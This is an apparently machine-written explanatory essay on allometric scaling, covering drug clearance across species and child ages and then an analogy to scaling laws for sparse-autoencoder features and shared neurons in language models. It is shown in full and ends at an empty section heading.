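Suppose CL_linear is 0.2 litres a day, Vₘₐₓ is 2 mg a day and Kₘ is 1 mg per litre. At a concentration of 100 mg per litre, the antibody has occupied nearly all of the target, and clearance is 0.22 litres a day. At 0.1 mg per litre, most of the target is free to remove more antibody, and clearance is 2 litres a day. Researchers would therefore learn almost nothing about the second term from monkeys given high doses. If they scaled those data to a low first dose in humans, the antibody could disappear about nine times faster than expected.

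No exponent can correct for this, because Vₘₐₓ depends on how much target the body makes and how quickly the body replaces it. Vₘₐₓ can also differ between people of the same weight. For example, the cancer antibody trastuzumab may behave differently in patients with large tumours, which carry more of its target. Some species lack a suitable target. Eculizumab blocks a human immune protein called C5 but doesn't bind the rodent version, so rodent studies can't detect this route at any dose.

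Developers can usually estimate the linear part from monkeys with reasonable confidence. Mallillin and colleagues say that the animal data are often insufficient to estimate the target-related values, so developers have to take them from laboratory experiments or published work. Patients may also form antibodies against the drug, which can speed up its removal even when the animals tolerated it well.

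### The same exposure can have a different effect

A perfect prediction of clearance would give the right concentration, but a concentration that is harmless in one species can be dangerous in another. The best-known example is the 2006 trial of TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero was developing to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases.

TGN1412 binds CD28, a receptor on T cells, which are white blood cells that direct immune responses. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one from recognising a foreign molecule and another through CD28. TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone. In animals, antibodies of this kind had mainly stimulated regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. TeGenero hoped for the same effect in patients.

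The starting dose was based on tests in cynomolgus macaques, which had tolerated 50 mg/kg without significant harm. The surface-area method described earlier gives a human equivalent dose of 50 × 12 / 37, or about 16 mg/kg, and the tenfold safety factor lowers this to 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero's choice of 0.1 mg/kg looked very cautious by the usual standards, because it was 16 times lower than that and 500 times lower than the dose the macaques had tolerated.

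On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received TGN1412 and two received a placebo. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six men had the drug before anyone could see how the first would react. Within about 90 minutes they developed headaches, fever, pain and falling blood pressure. They were having a cytokine storm, in which the immune system releases huge amounts of cytokines, the proteins immune cells use to signal to one another. Several organs began to fail within a day, and all six needed intensive care. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

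A better scaling exponent would not have prevented this, since the macaques had carried far higher concentrations of the drug without a similar reaction. The species differ in which T cells carry CD28. Effector memory T cells form after exposure to a foreign molecule and can release inflammatory cytokines quickly when exposed to it again. In humans, most CD4 helper cells of this type carry CD28, but in macaques they lose it. TGN1412 could therefore bind CD28 in both species, but it could not activate these cells in macaques.

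A calculation based on receptor occupancy would have given a much lower dose. For a 70 kg man, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg, which gives a concentration of 2.5 mg per litre in about 2.8 litres of plasma, or roughly 17 nanomoles per litre. TGN1412 occupies half of the CD28 receptors at about 2 nanomoles per litre, so the first dose would have occupied about 90% of them (17 / (17 + 2)). Keeping occupancy to 10% would have required a dose about 75 times lower.

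After the trial, the European Medicines Agency asked developers of high-risk drugs to consider the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose likely to have any effect in humans. Developers estimate it from receptor binding and experiments on human cells. For an antibody with a new kind of target, the MABEL is a better basis for a first dose than the highest dose animals tolerate, because it doesn't depend on animals showing the same harm as humans. But a trial that starts this low may need many more dose steps, and seriously ill patients who join early may receive too little of the drug to benefit.

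Mallillin and colleagues say that only a dose based on the MABEL could have contained the TGN1412 reaction, but its safety would have depended on how the developers estimated the MABEL. Human blood cells hardly responded to TGN1412 dissolved in an ordinary culture, but researchers later saw a strong cytokine response when they fixed the antibody to a surface. A MABEL based only on the first experiment could have been dangerously high. Treating one volunteer and waiting before treating the next, which European regulators now also expect, would have protected the other five even if the dose was too high.

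Two earlier disasters also involved harms that animal tests missed. Thalidomide caused limb defects in an estimated 10,000 children after testing in rodents, which are largely resistant to this effect. Fialuridine, an antiviral drug, led to five deaths and two liver transplants in a 1993 trial because it damaged human mitochondria in a way animal studies had not revealed.

Researchers can use body size to predict the rate of a process that species share, but not to find out whether the species share it. For that, they have to test human enzymes, blood proteins and cells before giving anyone the drug.

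## Does the law hold from newborn to adult?

Scaling a dose from adults to children avoids the differences between species, because a child has the genes for the same enzymes, transporters and blood proteins as an adult. Paediatric pharmacologists usually apply the fixed-exponent formula for scaling from one species, with a 70 kg adult in place of the animal:

CL = CL(adult) × (weight / 70)^0.75

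Suppose the kidneys remove a drug by filtration alone and blood proteins don't bind it. Its clearance in an adult is then about 120 mL/min, the normal filtration rate. For two younger patients, the formula gives:

- A child of 20 kg, typically five or six years old, has 0.286 of the adult's weight. Since 0.286^0.75 is 0.39, the predicted clearance is 47 mL/min.
- A newborn of 3.5 kg has 0.05 of the adult's weight. Since 0.05^0.75 is 0.106, the predicted clearance is 12.7 mL/min.

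By this estimate, the child needs 39% of the adult's daily dose, but dosing in proportion to weight would give only 29%. In *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling* (2026), Kudgus Lokken, Illamola and colleagues consider the formula generally adequate for children older than about two.

The formula is badly wrong for newborns. Kudgus Lokken and colleagues put filtration at birth at 2 to 4 mL/min in full-term babies, so the formula overpredicts it three- to sixfold. A newborn regularly given doses scaled this way would end up with three to six times the intended average concentration.

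### Kidneys and enzymes that are still maturing

Newborns clear many drugs slowly because their organs are immature as well as small. Little blood flows through the kidneys at birth, and filtration rises over the following days as the kidneys' blood vessels relax and the heart pumps more blood. In the liver, the adult enzyme CYP3A4 gradually replaces a fetal form, CYP3A7, and generally approaches adult activity within one or two years. Other enzymes develop on different schedules, so no single correction works for every drug that the liver removes.

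Blood proteins also complicate the scaling. A full-term newborn has only about half the adult concentration of alpha-1-acid glycoprotein, which binds many drugs. A larger fraction of these drugs is therefore unbound, which can partly offset the liver's immaturity.

The usual remedy is to multiply the allometric estimate by a maturation function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 with age:

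F = PMA^H / (PMA₅₀^H + PMA^H)

PMA is postmenstrual age, the length of the pregnancy plus the time since birth, so a full-term newborn starts at about 40 weeks. PMA₅₀ is the age at which the organ reaches half its mature function for its size, and H sets how steeply the curve rises. For kidney filtration, the published values are 47.7 weeks and 3.4. The newborn example then becomes:

1. F = 1 / (1 + (47.7 / 40)^3.4) = 0.355.
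2. 12.7 mL/min × 0.355 = 4.5 mL/min.

The function reaches 0.90 at one year and 0.98 at two, so it hardly changes the estimate for the 20 kg child.

The corrected estimate of 4.5 mL/min is still slightly above the measured range at birth, probably because birth itself speeds up maturation. Kudgus Lokken and colleagues report that filtration roughly doubles in the first week, but moving from 40 to 41 weeks raises F by only about 5%. *A unified population pharmacokinetic model of amikacin in paediatric patients*, which covers an antibiotic that the kidneys remove, therefore adds a separate term for time since birth while keeping the exponent of 0.75 and the same two maturation values.

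Pharmacologists count age from before birth because a correction based only on time since birth would treat a premature baby and a full-term baby born on the same day as equally mature. *When will the Glomerular Filtration Rate in Former Preterm Neonates Catch up* estimates that one month after birth, a baby born at 26 weeks filters only 18% as much as a baby born at 40 weeks. The figure rises to 63% at six months and 92% at three years. If the two babies weigh 1.2 and 4.3 kg at one month, size alone would predict that the premature baby filters 38% as much as the other. The maturation function multiplies this by 0.40, giving 15%, close to the estimated 18%.

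### An exponent that changes with weight

Wang and colleagues pooled seven earlier studies of the anaesthetic propofol, with 4,396 observations from 174 people who weighed between 0.68 and 122.7 kg. An exponent of 0.75 overpredicted clearance in children under 5 kg and underpredicted it in those between 5 and 15 kg.

A maturation function can correct the overprediction, but it can't correct the underprediction, because F never goes above 1. Wang and colleagues also worried about including both weight and age in one equation. The two are so closely correlated in children that the fitted effects of each can become biased and imprecise. They used weight alone and let the exponent depend on it:

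k = 1.34 − 0.79 × W^5.24 / (3.78^5.24 + W^5.24)

Here W is weight in kilograms. The exponent k falls from 1.34 at a hypothetical weight of zero, is halfway to its final value at 3.78 kg, and levels off at about 0.55 from 10 kg upwards. The table compares the clearances calculated from the two fitted equations.

| Weight (kg) | Clearance with exponent 0.75 (mL/min) | Varying exponent | Clearance with varying exponent (mL/min) |
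|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 199 | 1.02 | 94 |
| 9 | 404 | 0.56 | 643 |
| 20 | 735 | 0.55 | 1,010 |
| 70 | 1,880 | 0.55 | 2,020 |

The varying exponent reduced the typical prediction error from 160% to 49% of average clearance in newborns, and from 63% to 40% in infants. From toddlers to adults the differences were smaller, and the varying exponent did better in some age groups and worse in others. Wang and colleagues calculated these errors on the same patients they used to fit the equation, and they say it still needs testing on other data. They also don't know whether the fitted values would suit other drugs.

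The equation predicts that a 4 kg newborn clears 70% more propofol than a 3.5 kg newborn of the same age, whereas an exponent of 0.75 with a maturation function predicts only about 10% more. The 70% figure is odd because the larger baby's enzymes have had no extra time to mature. Clearance does rise very steeply with weight in this range, but mostly because heavier babies tend to be older.

### Size and age rise together

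Since children get heavier as they get older, a fitted exponent can absorb the effect of maturation. In the kidney example, the estimates use an assumed exponent of exactly 0.75 for size, and the maturation function accounts for the rest of the difference between ages. But a power law drawn through the newborn at 4.5 mL/min and the adult at 120 mL/min has an exponent of 1.10, and one drawn through the newborn and a 10 kg one-year-old has an exponent of 1.64.

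Exponents this high also appear in real data. When Wang and colleagues fitted the data for children under 16.5 kg separately, they got 1.68 for propofol, and they cite 1.44 for morphine in children under three years old. Neither exponent measures how clearance would change with size if maturity stayed the same.

In *Scaling clearance in paediatric pharmacokinetics*, Germovsek, Barker and colleagues (2016) collected 66 published clearance values for gentamicin, which the kidneys filter, and 57 for midazolam, a sedative that the liver breaks down. Adding a maturation function lowered the fitted exponent from 1.28 to 0.72 for gentamicin and from 0.82 to 0.57 for midazolam.

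The exponent and the speed of maturation can also compensate for each other. Midazolam clearance reached half its mature value at 55 weeks when the exponent was fixed at 0.75, but at 68 weeks with the fitted exponent of 0.57. A lower exponent predicts more clearance in a small body, so the model must assume slower maturation to match the data from the same babies. The same ambiguity can arise whenever two causes grow together, as model size and the amount of training often do in neural networks.

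Studying only adults avoids the complication of immature organs, but adult weights cover too narrow a range to show which exponent is correct. Between 50 and 100 kg, predictions from exponents of 0.67 and 0.75 differ by only 6%, which ordinary variation between people easily hides.

### Should the exponent stay at 0.75?

The main practical argument for fixing the exponent is that most paediatric trials are too small to estimate it. Danso, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacokinetics of Monoclonal Antibodies in Pediatrics*, simulated trials of an antibody whose true exponent was 0.75. With 30 children aged two to five and three blood samples from each, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.41 to 1.09. With 60 children aged two to 17 and five samples from each, it ran from 0.69 to 0.86. Danso and colleagues, who work for Johnson & Johnson, recommend standard exponents for antibodies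 in general, as the European Medicines Agency does when paediatric data are limited. However, because their simulation assumes that 0.75 is correct, it shows only that small trials estimate the exponent poorly and is not evidence for 0.75 itself.

A shared exponent also makes results easier to compare. *Pharmacokinetic–Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Pediatric Drug Development* recommends starting every analysis with an exponent of 0.75 and a maturation function, so that researchers can look for effects of disease and other factors beyond those of size and age. The maturation values for one drug could then help researchers analyze other drugs that the body removes in the same way.

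Germovsek and colleagues compared 18 equations and found that none beat this standard one in every age group. But their rule favoured the standard equation, because an alternative had to do better in all five groups and was penalised for its extra parameters in each. With all ages analysed together, estimating the exponent instead of fixing it at 0.75 clearly improved the fit for midazolam, even after a single penalty for the extra parameter. The estimated exponent was 0.57, more than three standard errors below 0.75.

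Even so, the choice of equation would rarely change what a doctor prescribes. For a typical newborn, the best-fitting equations implied midazolam doses between 24 and 44 micrograms per kilogram per hour, and doctors adjust newborns' doses in steps of about 25. For infants, the range was 144 to 195, with steps of 50. In both groups, the equations differ by about one step.

Critics object to applying the 0.75 exponent to growth within a species, since the theory behind it compares different species. Calvier, Krekels and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric scaling of clearance in paediatric patients*, tested the exponent with a physiological model of 12,620 hypothetical drugs. In one set of simulations, they tried to remove the effects of maturation and leave only changes in size. The exponent that matched the simulated clearance still ranged from 0.52 to 0.88 for drugs that the liver breaks down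 and from 0.50 to 1.20 for filtration. Using 0.75 produced errors of up to 278% in newborns.

The largest errors are weaker evidence than they seem. The simulations attributed all changes in kidney filtration to size, although filtration is low at birth partly because the kidneys are immature. Using an exponent of 1.20 instead of 0.75 would alone make the prediction for a 3.5 kg newborn almost four times too high, which accounts for the 278%. The range for the liver is more convincing, because those simulations assumed that children had fully mature enzymes. Calvier and colleagues also found that 0.75 predicts clearance accurately above the age of five if enzyme activity is close to adult levels.

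Kudgus Lokken and colleagues defend the fixed exponent even for newborns. They argue that the formula fails there because it lacks a maturation term, and that allometric theory remains valid at all ages. This defence is partly circular because, as Calvier and colleagues point out, researchers have tended to define maturation as whatever change in clearance the exponent of 0.75 leaves unexplained. Low clearance in a newborn then can't be evidence against 0.75, because a slower maturation curve will always account for it. Clearance higher than the formula predicts is a better test, and infants given propofol showed it. Kudgus Lokken and colleagues also cite an analysis of three antibiotics that the kidneys filter, in which an exponent falling from about 1.4 in newborns to 1.0 in adults fitted better than a fixed exponent with a maturation term.

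An exponent of 0.75 with a maturation function is still a sensible default for choosing a dose. It requires little data, and its errors are usually modest once a child is past infancy. In newborns, the maturation term matters far more than the exact exponent, so doctors need data on the drug itself or on others that the body removes in the same way.

*Physiologically Constrained Deep Learning in Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling*, a review from October 2026, proposes replacing fixed exponents with neural networks that learn the effects of size and age from data. It acknowledges that most of these methods lack clinical validation. A more flexible curve may predict typical children better, but it can't separate the effects of size and maturity if weight and age always rise together in the data. To separate them, researchers need data from babies of the same postmenstrual age who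 differ widely in weight.

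## Can the features of a model be counted and the count extrapolated?

In a neural network, the obvious counterpart to clearance is the number of features the model represents. Researchers who count features with a sparse autoencoder set the size of its dictionary before training, which limits how many features they can find. A pharmacologist may measure a dog's clearance badly, but doesn't have to set a maximum beforehand.

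### The dictionary limits the count

In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 12 million of them were alive. The rest were dead, meaning they had not activated once in 10 million tokens. Gao's team at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead.

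That leaves about 12 million live latents for Claude 3 Sonnet and 15 million for GPT-4. These counts don't show that GPT-4 has a quarter more features, because the share of dead latents depends heavily on the training method. In tests on the much smaller GPT-2, up to 90% of latents died when Gao and colleagues took no precautions. They prevented most of these deaths by choosing better starting values and adding a training term that makes dead latents account for some of the remaining error. A dead latent is therefore often a sign of poor training and doesn't show that the model has run out of features.

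The definition of a live latent also caps the count. Gao and colleagues keep the k largest latent activations for each token and set the others to zero. With k = 32, 10 million tokens produce 320 million activations, so whatever the model, no dictionary could have more than 320 million live latents.

Fixing k also means that the average latent fires on one token in every n/k, where n is the number of latents. With k = 32, that is one token in 4,096 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents and one in 524,288 for a dictionary of 16.8 million. Latents in the larger dictionary must fire less often on average, so they will usually look more specific, even though the model is the same.

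On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to fully train a dictionary of n latents grew roughly as n^0.65. A dictionary 128 times larger would then need about 23 times as many tokens, which is less than a fifth as many per latent. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise each latent would have almost no tokens to train it. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats the variety of the training activations as a separate variable that acts jointly with dictionary size.

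### The law for reconstruction error

Although the count depends on the dictionary, the error with which a dictionary reproduces a model's activations follows a fairly regular law. Gao and colleagues measure this error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average activation. For GPT-4 they fitted

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

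The first term is the reducible part of the error, which falls as the dictionary grows. The second is a floor that depends only on k. For k = 32, ln k is 3.47, and the law simplifies as follows:

1. The terms containing ln n add up to −(0.017 + 0.042 × 3.47) ln n, or −0.163 ln n.
2. The rest of the first exponent is −0.50 + 0.26 × 3.47 = 0.40, and exp(0.40) is about 1.49.
3. The floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47), or about 0.20.

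The error is therefore about 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20. Each row of the table has 128 times as many latents as the one before.

| Latents | Reducible part | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2.1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The first 128-fold increase lowers the total error by 29%, and the second lowers it by 18%. Even the middle row is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train their 16-million dictionary fully and left it out of the fitted series.

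The formula has the same form as the law for a language model's loss, but the floor is harder to explain. Gao and colleagues initially expected no floor for dictionaries, because a large enough dictionary could contain a latent for every possible activation. They added a floor term because it made the fit substantially better.

Their tentative explanation is that activations are partly unstructured noise. When they trained dictionaries on pure random noise in 768 dimensions, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of similar dimension. With an exponent of 0.04, a dictionary 128 times larger would reduce the error by only 18%. Over the range researchers can test, an error component that shrinks this slowly would be hard to distinguish from one that doesn't shrink at all.

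The remaining error has a large effect on the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million dictionary's reconstructions, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A more common measure compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero, and the same dictionary scores 98.2% on it. Gao and colleagues prefer the first measure because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a poor dictionary scores well by comparison.

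*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar law for dictionaries trained on embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a whole text. The texts were about 425,000 abstracts in astrophysics and computer science. The error fell with exponents between 0.12 and 0.18, and none of the latents were dead. The fits did not include a floor, but dictionary sizes ranged only from two to nine times the number of embedding dimensions, so a floor would have been hard to detect.

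These laws predict how well a dictionary of a given size will reproduce activations. They don't include the number of features, since n is only the number of latents the researcher supplied.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

The evidence closest to an allometric law comes from dictionaries trained on models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained them on a series of models with the same design and training setup as GPT-4. With k held at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell with a worse exponent as latents were added. The text gives neither the number of models nor their sizes, so readers can't calculate from it how the required dictionary size grows with model size.

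If the exponent changes with model size, there is also no single conversion factor between models. Suppose the reducible error falls with an exponent of 0.20 in a small model and 0.16 in a large one. Halving the error takes 32 times as many latents in the small model and 76 times as many in the large one, so the ratio between the two dictionary sizes depends on the target error.

Holding k constant also makes the finding harder to interpret. A larger model may have more features active at once. If so, 32 latents would capture a smaller share of each activation, and the error would be higher even if the total number of features were the same.

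*ScopeSAE* (2026) raises k in proportion to the dimension of the model's activations. It covers four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and concludes that larger models contain more separable factors. That may be true, but this approach has the opposite problem, because the dictionary's settings change along with the model. Four models from two families are also too few to separate the effect of size from differences in design and training.

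### Curved features could absorb latents

So far we have treated each feature as a single direction, but some features may need several dimensions. For example, a network could represent the day of the week as a point on a circle. Researchers call features that form such curves or surfaces feature manifolds. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how these manifolds could distort a count of features.

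In their model, the i-th most common feature appears in a share of the data proportional to i^−(1+α). If every feature is a single direction, each needs only one latent, and the best dictionary of n latents covers the n most common features. The error then falls as n^−α, and a dictionary twice as large covers twice as many features.

A manifold can use many more latents, each covering a smaller piece of it. Suppose the error on a manifold falls as n^−β when n latents cover it. If β is smaller than α, the dictionary reduces its error more by dividing common manifolds more finely than by finding rare features, so the number of features it finds grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)).

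Michaud and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and α was 0.5. A dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features. If we assume that β is 0.05, a short calculation gives almost the same result:

1. With m latents already on the manifold, one more reduces the error by 0.05 × m^−1.05, in units of the manifold's frequency.
2. A latent for the D-th most common feature reduces it by D^−1.5.
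3. In the best allocation these gains are equal, so D^1.5 = m^1.05 / 0.05.
4. If m and D add up to 100 million, m is about 97 million and D about 2.9 million.

With 1 million latents in total, the same calculation gives about 108,000 features, so a hundredfold increase in latents yields only 27 times as many features.

The exponent of 0.163 for GPT-4 could therefore be either α or β, since the error curve would look the same in both cases. If it is α, enlarging the dictionary from 131,072 to 16.8 million latents would yield 128 times as many features. If it is β, and if every feature is a manifold of the same kind and α is 0.5, the same enlargement would yield only about 43 times as many.

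Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds absorb many latents in practice. They estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. On log-log axes, the firing frequencies of latents ranked from most to least common fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But they define α so that the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative here. Their estimate therefore looks like a slip, and the slopes don't support the claim that α is large, though rarer latents might behave differently.

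Michaud and colleagues' estimates of β depend on the shape of the manifold. For points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and higher-dimensional spheres could use at least 10,000 latents before the error levelled off. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the error stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Real features probably vary like this, since they can be present more or less strongly. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the best argument against the problem occurring in real models.

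Michaud and colleagues also checked whether trained dictionaries use thousands of latents to divide up one low-dimensional manifold. If they did, many latents would point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. At one layer of Gemma 2, only a few did. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 such latents, and in the one dictionary examined closely, the neighbours were all dead. An image-recognition network had more, but these could have been duplicates. For language models, the evidence leans against manifolds taking up most of a dictionary.

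### The law changes from layer to layer

Gao and colleagues fitted their law at one layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) refitted the law to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, which cover all 68 layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

Zaher and colleagues fitted the law without a floor at three layers of the smaller model and got exponents from 0.12 to 0.23 for k = 50. With those exponents, a dictionary 128 times larger would reduce the error by 44% at the layer with the lowest exponent and by 67% at the layer with the highest. Adding a floor raised all three exponents to between 0.38 and 0.40. Without a floor, the flattening of the curve lowers the fitted exponent, so the exponent can depend more on the formula than on the layer.

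This also weakens an apparent match with GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues found that the exponent peaks about five-sixths of the way through both Gemma models, at values within roughly 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues' law gives for GPT-4 at k = 50. But the GPT-4 fit included a floor and these Gemma fits did not. Gemma exponents fitted with a floor are about twice GPT-4's, though they come from other layers.

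Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences between layers to the geometry of the activations. Layers where the activations form a more strongly curved surface have lower exponents in the fits without a floor. Across the larger model's 42 layers, curvature alone accounts for 93% of the variation in the exponent. A relation between geometry and exponent fitted to either model predicted the exponents in the other with an R² above 0.92. This is promising for extrapolation, because researchers could measure a large model's geometry without first training dictionaries of many sizes on it. So far, Zaher and colleagues have tested the relation only between two models of the same family that differ 4.5-fold in size.

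Most layers have dictionaries of only two widths in common. Two points always lie on a line, so the data can't show whether the error at those layers follows a power law. The larger dictionaries were also less fully trained. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers, three in each model. In both models the floors ranked in the same order as curvature, which would happen by chance about one time in 36.

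Dictionaries trained on 150 artificial surfaces gave clearer results. The number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. Curvature leaves error because a few active latents can only combine into a flat patch, and a curved surface bends away from it.

In an appendix, Zaher and colleagues argue that this leftover error would remain even with unlimited latents, as long as k is small. That conflicts with Gao and colleagues' observation, which seems mathematically right, that an unlimited dictionary could have a latent for every activation. Zaher and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious and leaves open what happens with unlimited latents. Either way, curvature can raise the error without adding any features, so we can't treat the remaining error as a measure of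 features yet to be found.

### An argument from the shape of the model

Theory might provide a count without any dictionary. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that the scaling laws for loss create a contradiction between two common assumptions. One is that superposition fully explains how networks represent features. The other is universality, the idea that two models with the same training data and the same loss learn the same features. The argument, which Katta doesn't test experimentally, has five steps:

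1. A model with d neurons in each layer has roughly d² parameters per layer.
2. Model B has twice as many neurons per layer as model A and a quarter as many layers, so the two have equal numbers of parameters. Earlier scaling studies found that changing a model's shape this much hardly affects its loss.
3. By universality, the two models have the same features.
4. Model B has half as many neurons in total, so it has to fit twice as many features into each neuron.
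5. How tightly features can share neurons depends on how rarely they are active. That is a property of the data, which is the same for both models, so B should not be able to pack them more tightly.

The last step relies on a lower bound. If a layer represents f features and a of them are active at once, it needs at least some constant times a × ln(f/a) neurons. Katta treats this minimum as the model's actual number of neurons, which would mean that model A has no more neurons than it needs.

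Suppose instead that a layer of A has 4,000 neurons and 1 million features, of which 100 are active at once. With the constant set to 1, the minimum is 921 neurons. A layer of B would have 8,000 neurons, 4 million features and 400 active at once, for a minimum of 3,684. B packs its features twice as tightly, but both have enough neurons unless the constant is above about 2. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that when few features are active at once, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. A model's capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many features it has.

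The fourth step assumes that each feature occupies only one layer. In a transformer, the design behind these models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so a feature can persist across layers. If every feature persisted through all the layers, B would have half as many features per neuron as A, and the contradiction would disappear.

The third step is doubtful too, because equal loss is weak evidence of identical features. If the importance of features falls as i^−1.5, the rarer half of a million features contributes only about 0.03% of the total. Two models could differ in all of those features and still have nearly the same loss. The next section covers a more direct test of universality, which is to count the neurons that separately trained models share.

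Katta compares a model to a cylinder, with parameters filling the volume and neurons covering the surface. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width and the number of neurons as its square. With a constant number of features per neuron, the feature count would grow as the number of parameters to the power of two-thirds, as an animal's surface area does with its volume. Katta doesn't draw this conclusion, and the bound doesn't imply a constant number of features per neuron. Even with a constant number, the exponent would be one-half if developers increased only the width.

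A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more features either. The squared overlap between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so doubling the width halves this measure of interference even if the model represents the same features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a toy model in which the number of represented features rises with width until every feature in the data is represented. A power law fitted to the narrower versions would overestimate the count in wider ones.

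### Do larger dictionaries split features without end?

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. For example, a latent for galaxies might become separate latents for different types of galaxy. If this feature splitting never stopped, the count would keep rising with the size of the dictionary, and there would be no total.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for splitting in dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents by matching each latent in a larger dictionary to the most similar one in a smaller dictionary. Some latents in the larger dictionaries covered a narrower topic within the subject of a smaller dictionary's latent, while others closely matched a latent in the smaller dictionary. They also report that Anthropic's larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained latents for concepts that were missing from the smaller ones. An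 increase in live latents can therefore come from both new features and finer divisions of old ones.

Gao and colleagues found some evidence that larger dictionaries do more than split the features found by smaller ones. They chose 61 distinctions that a good dictionary for GPT-2 might be expected to capture, and measured how well the best single latent matched each one. The matches generally improved as the number of latents increased. But this test covers only distinctions the researchers thought of in advance, so it can't be used to count all of the model's features.

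*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes that splitting eventually stops. It assumes that a model builds its representations from basic units called atoms, and argues that a dictionary too small to hold them all will recover roughly the most common ones. A dictionary with an entry for "tree beside a pavement", for example, would need a second entry to cancel the pavement whenever a tree stood alone. Separate entries for trees and pavements describe both scenes more efficiently, so they should remain in larger dictionaries. The theory predicts that as dictionaries grow, so will the set of persistent features, which appear in one dictionary and in every larger one.

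The prediction implies that persistent features are better to count than live latents. If their number levelled off as dictionaries grew, it would be a property of the model, and plotting it against model size could reveal an allometric law. The number might never level off for a manifold, because a manifold can always be divided into smaller pieces. The existing laws extrapolate only reconstruction error, for one kind of dictionary at a particular layer of a particular model.

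## Do neurons become more selective or sparser as models grow?

Neurons are easier to count than features because a network's design fixes their number, with no need to choose a dictionary size. But developers choose the design, so the total gives no information about what the network has learned. It is more informative to count only the neurons with some learned property, such as having a close counterpart in a separately trained model. The relationship between model size and the number of these shared neurons is the closest known parallel to an allometric law inside neural networks.

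### Counting the neurons that two models share

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, call these shared units Rosetta neurons. If two models trained separately both have a neuron that fires on the same passages, the neuron probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of training. The search for such pairs has four steps:

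1. Take two language models of about the same size from different model families, and run the same 10 million tokens of text through both.
2. Line up the activations. The two models may cut the text into tokens differently, so the comparison uses the stretches of text between boundaries that both models share.
3. Calculate the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
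4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

This rule sets no minimum correlation, so the count needs a control for chance. If the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would form mutual best matches. In practice, chance produces far fewer, probably because a few neurons are the best match for very many others. Dravid and colleagues scrambled the order of one model's activations, so that they were comparing neurons on different pieces of text, and found only about 20 to 100 pairs. This number did not grow systematically with model size. Untrained networks also gave few pairs and no trend.

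In trained networks, the count grew as a power of network size, count = c × N^α, where N is the number of neurons. This held in four families of language models (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The exponents were between about 0.5 and 0.7, with R² around 0.99. The number of neurons shared by three families at once also followed a power law. So did the number shared by image-generating and image-recognition models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, again with exponents of 0.5 to 0.7.

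With an exponent of 0.6, a 50-fold increase in neurons, from 40,000 to 2 million, multiplies the number of shared neurons by 50^0.6, or about 10. Their share of all neurons therefore falls to about a fifth of its starting value. An exponent of 0.5 would cut the share to 14% of its starting value, and an exponent of 0.7 would cut it to 31%.

These exponents describe growth with the number of neurons. Over the same range, the number of parameters grew about 300-fold, so an exponent of 0.6 in neurons corresponds to about 0.4 in parameters. Comparing this law with others, such as the law for loss, requires this conversion.

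### How firm is the exponent?

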